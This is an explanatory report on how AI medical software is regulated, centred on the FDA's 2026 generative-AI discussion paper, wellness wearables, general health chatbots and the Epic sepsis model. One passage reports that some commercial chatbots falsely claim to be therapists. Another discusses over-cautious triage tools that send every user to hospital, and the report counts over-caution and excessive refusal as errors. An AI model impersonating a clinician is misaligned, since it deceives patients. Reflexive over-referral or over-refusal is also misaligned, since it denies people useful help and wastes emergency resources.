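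The company and the government seem to be describing different parts of the product. The part that decides the dose is not generative. The FDA's two public documents refer to a "Conversation Service" and an "UpDoc Agent" but never mention a language model. FDA staff find AI devices largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, so they could easily overlook this one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) probably gives the most accurate description of UpDoc, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. UpDoc is a generative AI device if the term covers any device that uses a model to produce new text, but its clearance does not show that the FDA will accept medical judgements made by a language model.

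Other products are closer to that test. The FDA has given several generative tools breakthrough designation, which brings more contact with reviewers and a faster review. MedTech Dive lists two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, and one that analyses pathology images. RecovryAI, a start-up, announced the designation in 2026 for a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to patients recovering from joint replacement. The designation does not allow a company to sell its product, and the FDA can still refuse it.

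A pilot programme called TEMPO lets participating companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

### Two advisory meetings

The FDA began asking for outside advice on generative AI in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. Patient advocate Grace Cordovano told the committee that about 91% of patients in a recent survey wanted to know if AI was used in their care, MedTech Dive reported. The committee agreed that it may be important to tell patients and clinicians when a device uses generative AI.

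After the meeting, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

In November 2025 the committee discussed digital devices for mental health. Experts warned about people using unregulated chatbots for support. One of them, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

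### The discussion paper and its two axes

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations about evidence. Many companies had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and one trade publication mistakenly called it that. The FDA put forward the ideas described below for comment, along with 26 questions, and nobody has to comply with them. It also left open whether its existing legal powers would cover them.

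The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two axes. One is what the function does, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to taking action under a clinician's supervision and finally taking action alone. The other is how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's examples, some of which fit into this table:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
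|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Action without a clinician | Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

UpDoc gives advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, the kind of function the FDA rates as high-consequence. It needed no clinical study under the existing 510(k) route. Its fixed rules make it safer than a chatbot that invents a dose, but the two axes don't reflect that difference because they cover only what a function does and what happens if it is wrong, not how often it is likely to be wrong.

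The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output may be directive even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. Otherwise, a maker could add that phrase to any output to keep it from being treated as directive.

When a tool advises people whether to seek care, the agency also worries about both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. If 1,000 users have chest pain and 20 of them have an emergency, a tool that sends everyone to hospital misses nobody, but 980 people make the trip unnecessarily and the emergency department has less time for the 20. Developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to build that tool, so it is sensible to count over-caution as an error.

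Covington points out that the FDA does not explain which generative tools are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

### Ten elements of competence

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to the evidence needed before sale, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Doctors pass examinations on a sample of possible cases, then work under supervision. A generative device would go through benchmarking, a large set of standard tests without patients, followed by clinical confirmation in conditions closer to real care. The maker would test the finished product, not just the underlying model.

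The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk:

| Group | Element | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | Speed of escalation; too much reassurance; needless escalation |
| Safety | Scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift over a long conversation; refusing too often also counts against the device |
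| Safety | Uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on a diagnosis too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
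| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agentic | Taking actions | Safe planning, errors in connected tools, human approval before irreversible steps |

Agentic systems are those that carry out several steps by themselves, such as looking up a record and then ordering a test.

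The list does a good job of covering the problems of talking to patients. A conventional accuracy study of a chatbot would mostly have measured knowledge, the one thing the models in the Oxford experiment excelled at. Tests of information gathering and rewording would have come closer to measuring what went wrong. The tests for implausible values and accents would apply to a misheard glucose reading.

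The device maker would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and the people grading the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA may allow a language model to grade the answers if it meets the same standard of independence. The FDA also asks whether outside organisations could run the tests and manage the data. Public benchmarks are risky because a model may have seen the questions during training.

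### Five ways to confirm the result

Since benchmarks may not predict how a device performs in care, the FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour. The last column considers how each would work for a tool that talks to patients:

| Approach | What happens | Weakness for a conversational tool |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool processes information from past patients, with synthetic cases where real ones are scarce | The patients were answering somebody else's questions |
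| Shadow deployment | The tool runs during real care, but its output stays hidden | A hidden tool cannot hold a conversation |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors talk to the tool | Actors know which symptoms they are supposed to have |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | They judge the advice, not what the patient does with it |
| Prospective study | Investigators follow patients who use the tool, sometimes in a randomised trial | Slow and expensive |

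The FDA states that a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case, and cheaper approaches may well be enough for software that drafts notes for a doctor. They are much less adequate for patient-facing tools because, unlike a prospective study, they don't show whether people understand the answer and act on it. The Oxford experiment is a possible compromise. It randomly assigned ordinary people to a chatbot or their usual sources, put no patient at risk, and still exposed a failure that tests of the models alone had missed. The FDA could ask makers for a study like this before a trial with real patients, which would cost much more.

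### The median clinician

Many medical conversations have no single right answer, so a maker needs something to compare its device with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two of the FDA's suggestions: a panel of qualified clinicians who agree on the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice", meaning the one in the middle when clinicians are ranked by how well they do the task. The FDA adds that the right comparison may be with a generalist or a specialist, and that a device meant to assist a clinician could be judged by how well the two do together.

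A tool that performs as well as the median clinician, and therefore better than about half of them, could still make rare, serious errors that are hard to see in its average performance. If a tool gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, a study would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of observing such advice at least once, and far more to compare that rate with clinicians'. The FDA accepts that studies of these devices may not have the statistical power that reviewers traditionally expect, and it asks how large they should be.

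A fault in one model can reach everyone who uses it on the same day, while a poor doctor harms only that doctor's own patients. A device that matched the median clinician on average could therefore still do more widespread harm than any one such clinician could.

It may be fairer to compare a tool that people use at home with the help they would otherwise get than with a clinician. In the Oxford experiment, that help was mostly a search engine, and the chatbots did no better.

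### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring once it is on sale (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). The maker could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising.

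Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, strongly supports requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Both points are fair, and the second applies especially to tools that hold open-ended conversations.

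However, this trade would expose patients, rather than study volunteers, to the errors that monitoring found. Finding those errors also takes work. Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000, or about 300 a month. If clinicians reviewed 300 random conversations each month, they would have only about a one in four chance of finding a dangerous one that month.

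Conversations are easier to check than eye tests because they leave a written record, and a clinician can often tell from it that the advice was bad without examining the patient. The record would not include anything the patient left out, however.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would follow through. Earlier guidance allowed the agency to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers, while the ideas for testing before sale appear to fit existing processes. If the FDA gave up evidence before sale without gaining the power to demand it afterwards, patients would have the protection of neither.

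### The model underneath

Most makers of these devices will build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Google, rather than train their own language model. They may know little about how the model was made, and its developer may update it without asking them. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect such a change and respond to it, and suggests that contracts and technical controls may help. A change control plan is hard to use here because it has to describe changes in advance, and the device maker may not know what the model's developer is planning.

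To give reviewers more information, the FDA proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the agency confidential details, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, accuracy in subgroups, and commitments to announce updates. Device makers with permission could refer to the file without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can show the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug company.

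A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. The scheme is weak because it is voluntary, and a developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary users gains little from helping a few medical companies. The FDA asks what would make a file useful given the limited incentive to disclose. Innolitics expects developers to compete by offering files, which seems plausible only if medical customers become a large market.

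### Licensing software like a doctor

The competency idea came partly from academics. Innolitics lists three papers that the FDA cites: Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026); Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026); and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). Eglovitch quotes the FDA's account of two recent studies, which conclude that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device framework. They propose rules modelled on medical training, with licensing examinations, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting.

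Licensing is attractive because a licence covers a range of work, whereas the FDA authorises a device for a stated intended use. A chatbot that discusses rashes, sleep and medication in one conversation fits licensing better. Supervised practice would also reveal problems that an examination cannot.

But passing an exam shows less about a language model than about a person. When a medical student passes, examiners can assume many abilities they never tested, such as noticing that a patient is confused. The Oxford experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly for software. Careless doctors also risk their livelihood, and patients can sue them. A licence for software would need some equivalent, probably a company that is responsible for every mistake.

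The FDA borrows the examinations and the re-evaluation but does not propose a licence. It would still authorise a particular device for a particular use.

### Reactions to the paper

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS's *GenAI* summarised them after the 19 October 2026 deadline. The agency does not seem to have published a response by early December, though draft guidance is among its priorities for fiscal 2027. Covington warns that policy could take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

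The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It argues that without these, two companies could rate similar products differently. It is also concerned that if a small change in a product's description can lead to much heavier requirements, companies will design products to avoid crossing a boundary rather than to address risk.

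The Chamber objects to treating patient-facing tools as "presumptively higher risk". It points out that a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a drug today. That is a good reason to judge each tool by what happens after its output, but the FDA could do so and still start from a presumption of higher risk. Since most of the models' accuracy was lost when the Oxford participants used them, it seems reasonable to expect makers to show that patients can use their product.

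On competence, the Chamber would rather test whether a device performs specified tasks reliably than imply that it has human-like ability. Lenz similarly thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that the new terms may confuse more than they clarify.

Clinicians mostly worry about who will be blamed, and the provider groups Vaidya describes want it to be developers. A doctor can judge one answer but cannot rerun thousands of test conversations after each update. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, and that in her experience this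 doesn't always happen.

Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work and fear confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Their doubt is understandable because state boards license and discipline doctors, and Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with how practitioners prescribe legally marketed devices. If software examines a patient, makes a diagnosis and prescribes a drug, a state could regard that as practising medicine.

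The legal definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosis and treatment, with no exception for those that replace a clinician. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to make diagnoses without one. The agency therefore appears to have the authority to review such software, but its permission to sell a product would not necessarily mean that a state allows the product to prescribe.

Companies are responding to the uncertainty by avoiding uses that the FDA regulates. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work, and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. Vakili of UpDoc, who has already been through a review, praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership companies would face a patchwork of rules.

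Patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more than the products companies submit to it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, called for more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. The discussion paper covers only functions that legally count as devices. A person with diabetes needs a prescription to get insulin instructions from UpDoc but can ask a general chatbot for them for free.

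## Tools that no regulator reviews

A general chatbot can advise someone on insulin without FDA review because its maker does not sell it as a medical product. Other tools go unreviewed for other reasons, and the reason largely determines who checks the tool instead.

| Why the FDA does not review it | Example | Who checks it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Congress excluded it | Software that asks an insurer to approve a scan | Insurance regulators, who oversee the insurer's decision |
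| The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules | A wristband that estimates blood pressure for fitness | The maker, and consumer agencies if something goes wrong |
| The maker does not market it for medical use | ChatGPT | The maker, and the courts after harm |
| A hospital built it for its own patients | A sepsis alarm written by university staff | The hospital |

### Software that Congress excluded

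Besides some decision support software, patient record systems and administrative systems, the law exempts software that transfers or displays data or encourages a healthy lifestyle, according to the Congressional Research Service. Epic, a leading American supplier of patient record systems, makes a lot of administrative software. In August 2026, four health systems became the first to use its instant checks for prior authorisation, an insurer's advance agreement to pay for a treatment, according to *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems* (Hughes, 2026).

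This kind of software doesn't diagnose anything, so the FDA has little reason to review it, but it can still affect care. Plaintiffs in a 2023 lawsuit accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short elderly patients' stays in rehabilitation. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Federal rules require private Medicare plans to consider each patient's circumstances. The plans therefore can't refuse coverage based on an algorithm's estimate alone, but nobody has to test whether the estimate is accurate.

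The clinician who reads the advice is the only routine check on exempt decision support. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions with citations to medical journals, is on the market without FDA authorisation, apparently under this exemption. Its safety depends on doctors opening the citations, and the dermatology experiment with CORA showed that doctors can easily be persuaded by a citation that only seems to support a wrong answer.

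### Wellness products

On 6 January 2026, the day it relaxed its policy on decision support, the FDA also replaced its guidance on wellness products. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to examine a product that makes only wellness claims and poses little risk, even to decide whether it is a device. The claims can mention a disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it. A maker may therefore advertise that an app for tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not that it treats an anxiety disorder, even though someone with the disorder might use the app the same way in either case.

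The largest change is that a wearable may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose without review if it does not pierce the skin, serves only wellness purposes and does not claim clinical accuracy. Glucose sensors that use tiny needles still count as medical devices, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* points out. In 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device because blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing hypertension. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA's position was weak then and that the new guidance "guts" the warning.

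The wearable may also suggest that the user see a health professional, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or show a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be told to see a doctor but not why. Apple needed 510(k) clearance for its Hypertension Notification Feature because the feature tells users that they may have hypertension. Oddly, a competitor that displays an estimated blood pressure next to a "recovery" score needs no clearance, although many users will read the number as a medical result.

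If a wearable shows 125 when the true value is 150, the user may put off seeing a doctor. The FDA expects makers to validate values that look like clinical ones, but they can do the testing themselves and don't have to submit the results. The agency says that coverage under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. It also doesn't require makers to report injuries, so it may never learn of the problem. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous consumer goods that are not devices, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading advertisements, but neither tests wearables before sale.

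### General chatbots

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The company said more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

That sentence is relevant to the product's intended use but should not settle the question, since the FDA can also consider how a product works. A general chatbot that happens to answer questions about rashes is hard to call a medical device. A product that reads someone's laboratory results and explains what they mean is much closer to one, even if it carries a disclaimer. The FDA has not said publicly where it would draw the line.

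OpenAI tests its own models on medical questions, and doctors advise it, but no outside body has to approve the results. In an early independent test, published in February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases written by doctors, with variations in the patients' details. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of all the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. OpenAI has replaced its models since then, so the figure may no longer hold, and nobody has to repeat the test when a model changes.

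The case for leaving these products unregulated is that if chatbots refused every health question, people would turn to search engines or ask nobody, and some have no doctor to call. That is a good argument against banning health answers, but a weaker one against requiring a company with hundreds of millions of users to publish how often its product misses an emergency.

### Tools that hospitals build

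Some university hospitals write their own software. Duke University built Sepsis Watch and the University of California San Diego built COMPOSER to warn doctors of sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better if doctors treat it early. In a study that compared patients before and after San Diego introduced COMPOSER, deaths among those with sepsis fell by 17%, though other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

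The FDA's rules are mainly for companies that sell devices. Under its software policy, a licensed practitioner who writes a program solely for their own practice, and does not promote it to others, is not a manufacturer. The policy is less clear about a health system where thousands of doctors use the same program. The nearest precedent, a March 2025 ruling by a federal court in Texas, favours hospitals. The court struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated tests developed inside laboratories as devices, reasoning that such tests are professional services.

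A hospital that builds its own tool is also the one that checks it. It has good reasons to do both well, since it treats the patients and can be sued. It can also train the model on its own patients, which avoids some of the problems of moving software between hospitals. But in a national survey that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, only 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Most of these hospitals had bought their models from the supplier of their record system.

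### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates a patient's risk score every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The first version was a proprietary formula that gave a fixed weight to each piece of data. Hospitals had Epic's own accuracy figures but no independent study across many patients.

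Researchers at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of a sepsis prediction model in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of them. It therefore detected 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63.

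Even those figures overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of the 843 patients. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of them. So many false alerts can do harm, because nurses and doctors who see dozens of them tend to ignore the next one. The study did not measure whether any patient died as a result.

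Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Those codes show what the hospital charged for, not when the patient became ill. The reference standard was again in dispute, and with no regulator to settle it in advance, Epic chose its own.

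Later tests explained more of the failure. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model ranked patients well if the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It did little better than chance on predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test when someone suspects sepsis. The model had partly been detecting doctors' suspicions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that accuracy varied between hospitals, from an AUC of 0.47 to 0.83. Accuracy was lower at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

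In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it in the background at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before deciding whether to show its scores to staff (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026).

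| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Mass General Brigham |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60%, fixed for the comparison | 82% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 12% | 13% to 26% | 11% |

Wong and colleagues found that the new version beat the old one at every site, but false alarms are still the main problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. The threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60% was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

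The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%, although doctors may well have recognised sepsis in people who arrived so ill.

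Wong and colleagues also report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. With no regulator to order a recall or require a warning, each hospital had to decide for itself whether to upgrade.

The Epic model does not clearly belong in any row of the first table. The FDA's guidance has counted sepsis alarms as devices since 2022, but MedTech Dive reported at the time that the agency still had to work out how to enforce this. The FDA does not appear to have authorised the model or taken public action against Epic.

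Other companies have gone through review. The FDA created a device type for sepsis software in 2024, when it authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, and cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor under the same regulation on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). According to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026), Bayesian spent years working with the agency to agree on definitions of sepsis, test the model in varied hospitals, assess missed cases and excess alerts, and plan how to monitor it. Epic's customers learned most of what this work would have shown only after they had switched on the first version. Bayesian now competes with products whose makers did not do this work, so the next company has less reason to do it.

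### The proposal to exempt radiology AI

Harrison.ai's petition would have added another category of unreviewed tools. It covered software that finds suspicious spots on scans, software that assesses them, software that does both, and triage software like ContaCT. A company with one clearance for triage software could have launched other triage products without a 510(k). For the other three types, a clearance in any one would have exempted the company's later products in all three, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). A company cleared for breast cancer software could then have sold a lung nodule detector. The special controls would still have applied, but no reviewer would have checked beforehand that the company met them.

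Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology. The company sells software abroad that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray, while its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it blames regulation for the difference and describes patients whose lung cancer is found too late because no radiologist read the X-ray overnight.

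Most of the comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) pointed out that radiology AI can miss a finding without any visible sign of failure, and that a company's good mammography model is little evidence that its lung model is also good. The American College of Radiology asked for conditions if the FDA went ahead, including narrower eligibility for companies and mandatory participation in an outside registry, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

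The FDA refused in a letter dated 1 April 2026 and formalized the refusal in the September order. If it had not answered within 180 days, the law would have treated the petition as granted. An exemption depends partly on whether users can readily detect changes that make a device less safe. Harrison.ai said that radiologists could, because they look at the same images. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that a doctor often cannot tell whether a mark on a mammogram is right without a biopsy. The experiments on automation bias support the agency on this point.

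The FDA also disclosed that over several years it had put every 510(k) for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold. The reasons always included problems with the performance testing, and many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. This is evidence against the petition's assumption that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product properly. Harrison.ai reads the holds as a sign that the FDA asks for too much, which is possible. The fact that no application passed at the first attempt suggests that the requirements are at least unclear.

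Harrison.ai's fallback proposals are more modest. It wants the FDA to accept standalone accuracy studies in place of reader studies, to give more weight to data from abroad, and to count the time radiologists save as a benefit. It also wants the agency to track how often companies remove findings from a product during review. This tracking would take little effort and could partly settle whether regulation is what keeps broader tools off the market.

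### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no central agency like the FDA that reviews most devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations, usually private companies, that governments designate to certify products. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs a certificate. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so a sepsis score or a program that ranks cancer drugs would normally need one too.

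The regulation also covers hospital-built tools. Under Article 5(5), a hospital may make a device for its own patients without a certificate, but it must keep documentation, run a quality system and justify why no product on the market would be suitable. It must also publish a declaration about the device, so the public can learn that it exists even though nobody inspects it first.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including most diagnostic AI. Makers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and a deal between the Parliament and the member states in May 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. For uses listed separately in Annex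 III, such as emergency triage, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a reform of the device rules under which most of these duties would not apply directly to medical devices.

Europe shares the other gaps. Its device rules exclude lifestyle and wellness software. They also depend on the maker's stated purpose, so, as in the United States, they don't cover general chatbots. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but this doesn't help people judge the advice. Outsiders can also see less of the evidence than in the United States, because notified bodies don't publish a decision summary for most software.

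Britain still uses device rules based on older EU law, which let makers certify much low-risk software themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to tighten these rules. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a trial scheme in which companies, regulators and the health service test a few products together to find out where the rules don't fit. The first round had four products, and the agency chose seven more in 2025. The scheme informs regulators but does not authorise products or protect patients. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework during 2026.

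Health service organisations in England must assess the clinical risks of any health software before they use it, whether a company or the hospital wrote it, and a qualified clinician must sign the assessment. The hospital still does its own review, but it must record what could go wrong. American law has no equivalent rule.

### What American states have done

States have mostly regulated how AI may be presented and what patients must be told. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. California bars chatbots from implying that they hold a health care licence, and requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's care unless a professional has reviewed them. Another California law requires a doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, to decide whether an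 insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis or treatment.

These laws add some oversight of chatbots and insurers' software, but none requires accuracy testing, so a tool that misses half of all emergencies can comply as long as users are told it is AI.

In January 2026 Utah tried something closer to supervised practice when it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone. This method may not work for tools that detect sepsis, because a wrong renewal is easier to spot than a missed sepsis case. State experiments also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal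 policy.

### Are the gaps a mistake?

Many tools go unreviewed by design. Congress wrote the exclusions, and the FDA announced its wellness policy openly, although Gonzalez and Newberger note that it did not ask for comments first. Reviewing every step counter and appointment system would take staff away from software that reads scans. Unreviewed tools can also help patients. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, linked another Epic risk score to automatic calls for its emergency teams, and a study found that deaths fell by 18%, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

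Supporters of light regulation can even cite the sepsis model. Academics found the fault, and Epic rebuilt the product within about a year without any agency having to act. A company waiting for a new clearance might have taken longer.

But the correction came three years after the model's release, and it depended on a university hospital with the data, staff and curiosity to check. Most hospitals could not have done the study. The correction was also incomplete, because so many organisations kept the old version. Whether a tool is reviewed depends more on how its maker describes it and where its data come from than on how dangerous it is. A worklist program for head scans needs FDA clearance, while a sepsis alarm that ran in hundreds of hospitals never received it.

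The gaps in review do the least harm where users can see a tool's mistakes. People notice a wrong appointment time or an absurd step count, and they stop using the product. A single doctor could not have noticed that the sepsis model missed two in three patients with sepsis, because finding that out took records from 38,455 hospital stays. For tools whose mistakes are this hard to see, a useful minimum would be to require sellers to publish accuracy figures from hospitals that did not help build the model. American policy is moving the other way by ending the model card requirement for record-system vendors.
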